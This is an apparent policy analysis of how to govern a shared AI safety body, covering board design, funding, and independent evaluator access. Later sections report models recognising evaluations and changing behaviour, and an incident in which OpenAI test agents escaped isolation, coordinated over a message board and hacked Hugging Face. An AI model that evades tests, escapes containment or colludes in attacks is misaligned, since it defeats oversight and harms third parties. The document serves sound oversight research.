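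In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body whose board "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. One seat for each group would satisfy that wording. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, based partly on an interview with him, describes a board with an independent majority, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development. Because the framework itself doesn't specify that majority, founders who adopt his plan should write it into the bylaws.

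The working group was discussing candidates for SAFA's chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, but the reports don't specify the powers of these roles. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. 李 also lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist. According to ETV Bharat, the companies had already approached Krishnan to be chief executive and Prabhakar as another possible head.

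Candidates from both parties might help SAFA survive a change of government. But the companies that SAFA would oversee were choosing its leaders before anyone had announced what powers those leaders would have. A chief executive who accepts the job before asking for the right to inspect models has little to bargain with.

The two outside proposals differ on how much a board can achieve. Thomas thinks the board's composition may be the most important choice in the design. He wants independents to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and he wants member developers to elect the industry governors rather than each appoint one. Any vote cap would have to apply to these elections too, or a leading firm with half the votes could fill most of the industry seats.

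Nguyen and colleagues trust board composition less. They would have separate institutions for writing safety specifications, building test equipment and evaluating models. Organisations such as RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, would evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations.

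A shared body needs both an independent evaluator and an independent decision-maker. A good board cannot by itself guarantee that a leading firm won't control the evidence. Separate institutions would make such control harder, but when an evaluator finds a serious fault, someone still has to decide whether the model can be released with a partial fix. If the leading firm controls the board that decides, it can accept the finding and release the model anyway.

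### Nomination and removal

A leading firm can influence a council without putting its own employee on it if it can choose which outsiders to nominate. It can pass over anyone who has opposed a release and nominate people who are honest, well qualified and inclined to agree with it. No rule on conflicts of interest would exclude these nominees, because they have no conflict.

Thomas proposes that a nominating committee with an independent majority choose each candidate for an independent seat. The candidate would then need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This would keep out people whom either side distrusts, and a firm would find it harder to dismiss a member as an enemy if the industry had accepted that member.

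Requiring a majority of industry governors to approve each new independent could also leave seats empty. On a board with 12 independents and 10 industry governors, a candidate would need six industry votes, so five industry governors could reject everyone. After two independent seats became vacant, the board would be split 10 to 10. The bylaws could let an outgoing independent stay until a successor is approved, but then industry governors could keep a friendly member indefinitely by rejecting every replacement. It would be better to let the nominating committee fill the seat on its own after two rejections.

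The first council has no sitting independents to approve it. Thomas suggests that a statute could name the first independents or set up a selection committee. SAFA has no statute, so its founders would have to create that committee. They could hold a minority of the committee's seats and bar committee members from serving on the council.

Thomas also wants staggered terms of more than four years, so that nobody can replace the whole board at once. Staggering gives limited protection on a board with a thin majority. If two of the 12 independent seats open each year, the industry governors could gain the two extra votes they need in one year. A council of nine with no firm delegates would be more secure. If three seats opened every two years, a firm that started with no allies would have to win two rounds of appointments to get a majority of five.

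Under Thomas's proposal, only the board could remove its members. He argues that this would protect them from the president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. It would not protect them from the firms if a simple majority could remove a member, because ten industry governors and two allies could then expel a critic. Removal should require a stated cause and the votes of most of the other independent members.

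### Conflicts, expertise and time

Council members should not own shares in a member firm or take consulting work from one, and their research funding needs the same scrutiny as their pay. Future employment is harder to deal with, because a council member who hopes to join the leading firm in two years has a reason to please it now. The body could bar council members from working for a developer for a period after they leave, and pay them during that period.

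Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink an already small pool of qualified candidates. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the government's testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months. A former employee of an AI developer may be the best person to interpret a test, so someone who left years ago and sold their shares should be eligible.

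Another answer is to need fewer technical experts on the council. Thomas disagrees with Hassabis and wants governors with judgement and experience of confronting powerful organisations, while technical staff draft the rules and enforcement staff run the tests and audits. He is probably right about most of the seats. But a council with no technical members cannot tell when its staff are wrong, so a council of nine might reserve three seats for people who can scrutinise test results themselves.

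Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers for evaluators and scholarships that students repay with public service, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer. Thomas suggests a standing committee of safety officers from the firms, which would report emerging risks directly to the board. The officers could hold licences from the body, which would help them find work elsewhere if an employer punished them for speaking up.

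Part-time members are easier to recruit but have less time to question other people's conclusions. Hassabis proposes that developers submit models up to 30 days before release. A council member who works two days a month would have about two days to review a model that the developer's engineers have studied for months. Such members will tend to rely on whoever writes the summary. At least the chair and the technical members should work full time. They would then depend on the salary, so it would be safer to appoint them for one long, non-renewable term. They also need legal protection, since a firm could otherwise threaten to sue them personally over a halt.

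### Two cases from single companies

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel, reviews the company's decisions about content on its social networks. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations on wider policy are advisory. An AI council with the same division of power could order a developer to correct one harmful answer but only advise it not to release the model, which would leave the most important decisions with the developer.

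In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, writes that the self-governance measures Meta began around 2018 seemed intended to forestall government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. A panel that rules on posts would need the right to inspect the company's internal records to find such evidence.

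According to CNA, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, can appoint a majority of the company's board and also advises the leadership on major decisions about AI risks. In October 2026 the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined trustees who included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. None of the three became known for work in AI, which fits Thomas's view of what overseers need.

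A board majority can normally replace a chief executive, so the power to appoint that majority gives Anthropic's trustees influence over decisions that no adviser can control. But if the trustees object to a release, they have to persuade directors who may disagree, or wait until they can appoint new ones. The trust's independence depends on who chooses the trustees and whether shareholders can change its powers. The trust also covers only Anthropic, so directors who delayed a dangerous model there would have no power over a similar one at OpenAI.

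Under the White House accord of September 2026, an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the reports of internal and external auditors, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The committee may know its own company well, but it would not see rivals' test results, so it could not tell whether its company's standard was unusually low. A shared council could compare results across companies.

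### The two-key rule

A two-key rule applies the idea of a double majority to safety rules. The member firms write the rules but can relax them only with the council's approval. Suppose a rule gives testers 30 days with each new model, and SAFA's three founders, all in a hurry, vote to cut that to 10. No cap or quota would stop them, but the council could block the change.

The bylaws need a definition of a relaxation, so that firms cannot disguise one. Let $P$ be the set of releases that the old rule permits and $P'$ the set that the new one permits. The change is a relaxation if

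$$P' \not\subseteq P,$$

which means that the new rule permits at least one release that the old rule forbade. A proposal that tightens the tests for biological risks but loosens those for hacking therefore needs both keys. So does an exemption for one firm. The council would decide doubtful cases.

To relax a rule, the council should require approval from a set share of all its seats, so that absences count against the change, as they do at the IMF. A firm would then gain nothing by leaving seats empty, or by giving a grant to a critic's university to create a conflict of interest that keeps the critic from voting. A halt should require only a majority of the members present, because otherwise a firm could use the same tactics to block it.

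The council may also have to tighten a test quickly, for example when its questions leak into training data and models learn the answers. The members should be able to reverse the change without the second key within the month suggested earlier, since they would only be restoring the rule that both sides had accepted. After that month, the tighter test would have the same protection as any other rule.

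A more serious objection is that firms will write weak rules if they know that strict ones will be hard to remove. It would help to let the firms adopt a strict test for a six-month trial. The test would then lapse unless they made it permanent, and the lapse would not count as a relaxation. To stop the firms from keeping every rule on trial, the bylaws could allow only one trial for each test.

Under the two-key rule, rivals can still aim a costly test at the leading firm, because they can tighten a rule without the council. The leader should be able to ask the council to suspend a new rule on the ground that it has no safety purpose. The rule could stay in force while the council considers the request.

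The two-key rule must also require the council's consent for any change that weakens its own seven rights. Otherwise the body's members could keep the rule but vote to halve the council's budget or give themselves the power to dismiss council members. Even with this protection, the bylaws alone cannot prevent members from leaving the body and founding another one without a council.

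## Funding that does not buy control

A member that dislikes a council's decision can stay in the body, keep its votes and pay less next year.

### Dependence without a demand

Suppose a safety body has a budget of $100 million, half of it from firm A, and A decides each autumn how much to give the following year. In spring, a researcher proposes a $500,000 study of whether A's models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The director guesses that the study would raise the chance of A withdrawing by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is 5 per cent of $50 million, or $2.5 million, which is five times the cost of the study.

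In general, if a firm pays a share $s$ of a budget $B$, and a project raises the probability of its withdrawal by $p$, the project has a hidden cost of

$$psB.$$

For a firm that pays 5 per cent of the dues, the same study would have a hidden cost of only $250,000.

Even an honest director might turn the study down, because losing A's funding would mean dismissing perhaps half the staff. More likely, the researcher foresees this and proposes something else, so the minutes would contain no refusal or threat. The body could publish the proposals it rejects, with reasons, but that would not reveal the studies that researchers chose not to propose.

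Credit ratings provide some evidence that financial dependence can affect an assessor's judgment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

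### A reserve against withdrawal

A body can afford to annoy its largest payer if it could survive that firm's departure. The reserve it needs is roughly

$$R = sBT,$$

where $s$ is the leading firm's share of the funding, $B$ is the annual budget and $T$ is the number of years needed to replace the money. With a budget of $100 million and two years to find new funding, a firm that pays 50 per cent requires a reserve of $100 million, and one that pays 25 per cent requires $50 million.

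The formula assumes that no new money arrives during the two years. If other payers filled the gap at a steady rate, half as much would be enough. But the larger figure is safer, because a second firm might also leave, or a fall in AI share prices might make every member short of money at once.

If a departing member must keep paying for $n$ years after giving notice, the body needs a reserve of only $sB(T-n)$, so one year's notice would halve both figures above. But the firm might refuse to pay and wait for the body to sue, so money the body already holds is more reliable than payments it is owed.

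The founders should pay for the reserve at the start, while none of them has a grievance. A body that saved a tenth of its budget each year would need ten years to collect $100 million, and would depend on A throughout. A member that leaves should not get its share of the reserve back. Members should also need the safety council's consent to spend the reserve on ordinary costs. Otherwise, the leading firm could persuade them to run it down before a dispute.

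### Comparing dues formulas

The dues formula determines $s$. The table uses the five firms from the voting examples, with AI revenues in the ratio 50:20:15:10:5 and a budget of $100 million. The reserve covers two years without A's dues.

| Rule | Dues of A, B, C, D, E, in $ million | A's share | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | $40 million |
| In proportion to revenue | 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 50% | $100 million |
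| Capped at 25% of the budget | 25, 25, 25, 16.7, 8.3 | 25% | $50 million |

Equal dues make the body least dependent on A, but E pays as much as a firm with ten times its revenue. E may decide not to join, or the members may keep the budget down to what E can afford. Equal dues suit a body like SAFA, with three rich founders, better than one that wants smaller developers as members.

Dues in proportion to revenue are easier on E and fairly easy to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. They also make the body most dependent on the firm it will find hardest to control. Dues could instead depend on the computing power each firm uses to train models. This would track danger more closely, because a company can train a dangerous model before earning anything from it. But outsiders can't easily verify how much computing a developer has used, and the developer would have a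 reason to underestimate it. The formula should exempt computing used for safety tests, so that testing doesn't raise a firm's dues.

Capping each firm's dues at a quarter of the budget halves the reserve, but A's rivals have to cover the $25 million a year that A saves. C now pays as much as A on less than a third of A's revenue. It might be better to leave the other firms' dues alone and raise the $25 million from insurers, foundations or companies that use AI. As long as a separate formula sets the votes, none of these rules needs to change anyone's voting power.

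An endowment would remove the yearly funding decision, because the body would invest a large sum and pay its expenses from the returns. RAND Europe's *Identifying options for more resilient cancer research funding in the UK* describes how Cancer Research UK came to prefer an endowment as its new source of funding because the income would be more predictable. The charity's research commitments had fallen by 19 per cent in real terms over five years. A safety body that spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year would need $2.5 billion to support an annual budget of $100 million.

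That is a lot of money, though not absurd for this industry. The bigger problem is that testing costs may grow much faster than the body's investments, and it would then have to ask the firms for more money. If the leading firm donates its own shares, the body should sell them at once, because otherwise its endowment would lose value whenever it announced that the firm's new model was unsafe.

### The accounting-standards fee

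A statutory levy makes dues compulsory. The leading firm may still pay the most, but it can't reduce its payment when it dislikes a finding. It could lobby the legislature to cut the levy, but that is slower and more public than skipping a payment.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the rules that American public companies follow in their accounts. Until 2002, it relied partly on voluntary contributions from those companies and their accounting firms, which could give less if they disliked a rule. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001, Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 109 of the Act introduced a mandatory annual fee on public companies, in proportion to their stock-market value, so that the board would not have to ask for money from the companies that must follow its rules.

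The Act did less about financial auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, it created a non-profit corporation to decide who may perform audits, investigate auditors and set fines. But companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Thousands of companies pay the accounting fee, so even the largest pays a small part of the total. If three AI developers paid a levy, at least one would pay a third or more of it. A legislature could reduce that share by also charging cloud providers, chip makers and large business users of AI.

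Without a statute, SAFA's founders could still imitate a levy by contract. Each could promise to pay for five years under a fixed formula, with no right to withhold money during a dispute. A court could enforce the debt, but any firm could refuse to renew after the five years.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

A body with secure funding must still decide who pays the auditors it certifies. Duflo and colleagues studied this question in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

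The scheme had reasonable safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could remove those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, because plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

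The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development projects. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

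Near the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system to measure how false the ordinary reports were. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks placed only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of readings.

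The new system made such false readings about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. It was incomplete, however, since auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of plants in the narrow band for smoke particles, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

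Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The researchers think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

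### What carries over to AI auditors

The experiment is good evidence that a conflict of interest can corrupt technical measurements even when auditors are licensed, and that a different system of payment and checking can fix much of the problem. It can't show which part of the new system caused the improvement, because every treated plant got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together. Reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

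They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a plant could still choose its auditor, the auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency no matter who paid the fee. Without back-checks, the plant could bribe the auditor. A safety body that copied only the central pool would therefore be relying on the easiest part of the experiment to work alone.

Back-checks are harder for AI. Two competent chemists who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions because one found better ways to draw out a dangerous skill. If pay depended on agreement with the back-check, an auditor who had found something new might leave it out. The body could limit pay for accuracy to tests that others can repeat exactly. For other tests, it could occasionally give auditors a model in which its staff had planted a fault,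 and see who finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports the change.

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. In the study's first year, 42 firms audited the plants. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, each developer will soon know all of them, and each evaluator will know it will meet the same developer again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn about the client. Evaluators need time to learn how an AI developer works, so two or three years might be suitable.

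A bigger difference is that the researchers raised the central pool themselves, so the plants had no power over it. In an AI safety body, the developers would fund the pool. Pooling would stop a developer from punishing one auditor, but if A supplied half the money, every auditor would still know that A could shrink the pool. Central payment therefore needs to be backed by a reserve or a levy.

Honest reports would also have less effect without a regulator. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat authorities had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. SAFA has no comparable penalty, so a developer might read an accurate report and not act on it.

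### Who pays AI evaluators

If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had paid equal fees in the 2025 financial year, each would have paid about $500,000. That amount is trivial for the companies, but the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one member left.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for outside research that began in late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with three foundations and the individual donor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum reports that the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. The fund supported some useful work, including a test of whether models can help people solve practical problems in virus research.

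The fund mixed developers' money with donations and gave the pool to an outside manager, which was a sensible way to separate researchers from the firms. That separation ended after the manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, whose board consists entirely of member firms' employees, took over and now decides what to do with the remaining money. The two rounds left less than $3 million, so the fund is closer to a one-off gift than an endowment. A safety body's council should choose a replacement manager in advance.

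Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is much larger and more direct. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, each company "expects" to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. This is a forecast of each company's own spending, and some of Anthropic's could go to other evaluators. The joint press release that Accenture published describes the purpose more loosely as "AI safety". In October 2026 an opinion article in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, claimed instead that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator.

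Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. It defended this as urgent, but said that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June. Until that funding exists, Anthropic plans to use several evaluators with different funders, and Accenture may evaluate other developers too, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Several evaluators would be better than one, but if Anthropic selects them all, each still has a reason to seem agreeable to it.

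Accenture's other business with Anthropic may threaten its independence as an evaluator more than the evaluation fee does. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even a fee of $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of it. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An Accenture evaluator who reported a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues sell to clients.

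On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for such evaluators to be independent, with no significant other business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. A contract can meet the second by paying the same fee whatever the evaluator finds. But if the developer decides whether to renew the contract, future fees may still depend on the findings, as they did for the auditors in Gujarat. A fixed term without renewal, or renewal by the safety body, would prevent this.

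METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It was in talks to join Anthropic's programme at its own expense. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so an evaluator can raise substantial funding without developers. The Straits Times reports that critics, including David Sacks, still object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative points out that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. These ties deserve disclosure, but they give Anthropic less control than a contract would, because Anthropic can't cancel a donor's grant when it dislikes a report.

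Evaluators that refuse cash may still accept help in kind. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's website as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had supported its research with credits for using their models. A safety body should count such credits as funding, because without them the evaluator would have to buy the computing or do less work. It should value them, along with free computing time and borrowed engineers, at replacement cost.

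Counting contributions in kind can substantially change a founder's share of the budget and the reserve needed to replace its support. Suppose three founders each pay $20 million a year in cash, and A also lends engineers and computing worth $40 million a year. If only cash is counted, A supplies a third of the budget, and a reserve covering two years of its contributions would be $40 million. With the loans included, A supplies $60 million of a $100 million budget, and the reserve should be $120 million.

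Only the developer can supply credits for testing its own model. An evaluator can't study Claude with credits from OpenAI, for example. The body's rules should require every developer to supply a fixed amount of computing for tests of its own models, and forbid it to reduce that amount during a test. The body should buy any other computing with money from the common pool.

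## Testing and information when the leading firm knows most

Even with free computing, an evaluator sees only the model version and records that the developer chooses to share. A shared body with fair votes, an independent council and secure funding could therefore still approve whatever the leading firm presents. The firm's control over information can affect every stage of a decision: defining which models the rules cover, getting access to a model, choosing the tests, interpreting the results and ruling on the release.

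### From threshold to decision

Governments have mostly decided which models to cover by how much computing their training used. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. An American order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, relays four ways to build a frontier model below such a threshold. A developer can retrain a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge one, or let the finished model do more computing each time it answers. Ansari suggests that with the last method, a capability that would otherwise need $10^{26}$ training operations might need only $10^{24}$.

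The extra computing can simply mean more attempts. If a model solves a hacking task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and can tell when it has succeeded, its chance of solving the task within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of single attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A leading firm that helps write the threshold could define it by single attempts and keep this model out of scope without misreporting anything.

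*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) suggests defining covered firms by computing, revenue and research spending. A safety body could add capability scores and cover any model that meets one of the criteria, so a developer would have to stay below all the thresholds to avoid coverage.

The threshold should also apply before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes risks emerging during development.

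Once a model is covered, the quality of the testing depends on what the developer lets testers do. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to measure testing as

$$\sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i,$$

where evaluator $i$ works $h_i$ hours, $\iota_i$ is a weight for independence and $\alpha_i$ is a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and sending it questions through the ordinary interface counts as 0.2. A fully independent tester would need 1,000 hours at the ordinary interface to match 200 hours with full access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but they correct a real distortion. Outside evaluators often get less access than a company's own testers, so a plain count of hours overstates how thorough they could be.

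A developer can also influence the result by choosing which version of the model to submit. It might supply a copy from early in training, or one whose safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests, which hides what the model could do if somebody got past them. According to CAISI, developers frequently give the US government's testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed. To check that the developer later releases the model it submitted, testers can record a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the released model. Ansari counts lying about which model is running among the threats to oversight, so the body's staff should compute the second hash themselves, on the developer's servers. The approval should also specify the tools and computing time the model may have, because the hash doesn't cover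 these.

A developer that supplies the test already knows how its model will score. Even an honest developer's evidence has gaps that an outsider can't easily see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's claims about AI doing AI research, relied substantially on Anthropic's own tests, monitoring and staff survey. A reviewer in that position can judge whether the evidence supports the claims, but will struggle to notice that relevant evidence was never collected. The body should therefore write some tests itself and keep the questions secret until it uses them.

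*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. A good score may therefore mean that the model is safe, but it may also mean that the model recognised the test. The engineers who trained it have the best chance of telling the difference, since they have watched it do ordinary work. Testers need records of that work along with the scores to judge for themselves.

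Finally, the firm can leave the council little time to decide. Under a 30-day testing period like the one Hassabis proposes, it could supply the model on the first day and the training records on the twenty-fifth. The period should start only when the body's staff confirm that they have everything, and pause whenever the developer leaves a request unanswered.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows in unusual detail what one outside team received. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their only payment was about $400,000 in free computing credits.

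Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI first invited them for two days and then back twice, for six days in all. The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI added 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board.

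The team could check this larger set of transcripts because it also had the messages. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With the transcripts alone, the team would have had to trust OpenAI's selection.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. One of them, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the design of the hacking test contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good, and whether the incident was part of a pattern. The question of a pattern became important in November, when California sued OpenAI and the state's attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's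 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's report can neither support nor refute that allegation.

The Decoder reports that METR believes investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the team spoke with nine researchers in some depth but could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team also had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching the company's systems.

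OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. For commercial reasons, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the private version had over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others and wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also admitted that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stand by their conclusions. They had refused OpenAI's money but still depended on its goodwill. If members of a shared body had to admit investigators after every serious incident, evaluators would have less reason to worry about the next invitation.

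### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company. Anthropic began with METR in October. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and conclusions instead.

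Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined deletions, but METR may dispute these in public without revealing the deleted material. In March, METR (2026) had already read the full version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and publicly assessed the company's deletions. Such assessments can tell readers of a censored report whether somebody who saw the missing parts thought they mattered.

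Other evaluators get less independence. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic compares its system to regulators' practice of stationing examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose its evaluators and wrote their terms, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

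OpenAI's programme, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, followed on 16 November with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against their developer (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). A Transluce team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error).

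The assessors can examine source code, training data and unreleased models, but their access to people is much narrower. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

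Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the promise of employee-like access. The restrictions on conversations alone justify that view, because an evaluator who must ask for people by name is unlikely to learn of a problem that nobody has already mentioned.

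The two programmes will also produce reports that are hard to compare, because METR sees much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A shared body could write one access agreement for all its members, so evaluators would no longer have to negotiate access with the company they are about to judge.

### Rivals as inspectors

Many of the people best qualified to judge Anthropic's newest model work for OpenAI or Google. An OpenAI engineer would quickly spot a weak test, but would also learn how Anthropic had trained the model and take that knowledge back to OpenAI. If the inspection found a security hole, a competitor would know about it before Anthropic had fixed it. Anthropic does not share its architecture even with METR, so it is very unlikely to show it to OpenAI.

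The body can avoid this with permanent inspectors who work for no member, sign confidentiality agreements and show their evidence only to the safety council. Member firms would learn whether the model passed, what kind of fault it had and whether the developer must fix it. Even that can reveal too much, because rivals who hear that a model has failed a test for automated research know roughly how capable it is and that a launch is near. The body could therefore send members routine results in a standard form after a fixed delay, but it should tell them at once about any fault that might also exist in their own models.

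Engineers from the member firms can still help. Thomas would temporarily assign them to the committees that write audit rules, where they could apply their knowledge without seeing a competitor's model. The body's permanent staff should write the test questions, since engineers who knew the questions could help their employers train models for them.

Mehta goes further and would let rotating staff from AI companies join the groups that respond to warnings, if they step aside when a warning concerns their own employer. Stepping aside prevents favouritism, but an OpenAI engineer could still read every warning about Anthropic and Google. A shared body should keep rotating staff away from all confidential evidence about particular firms.

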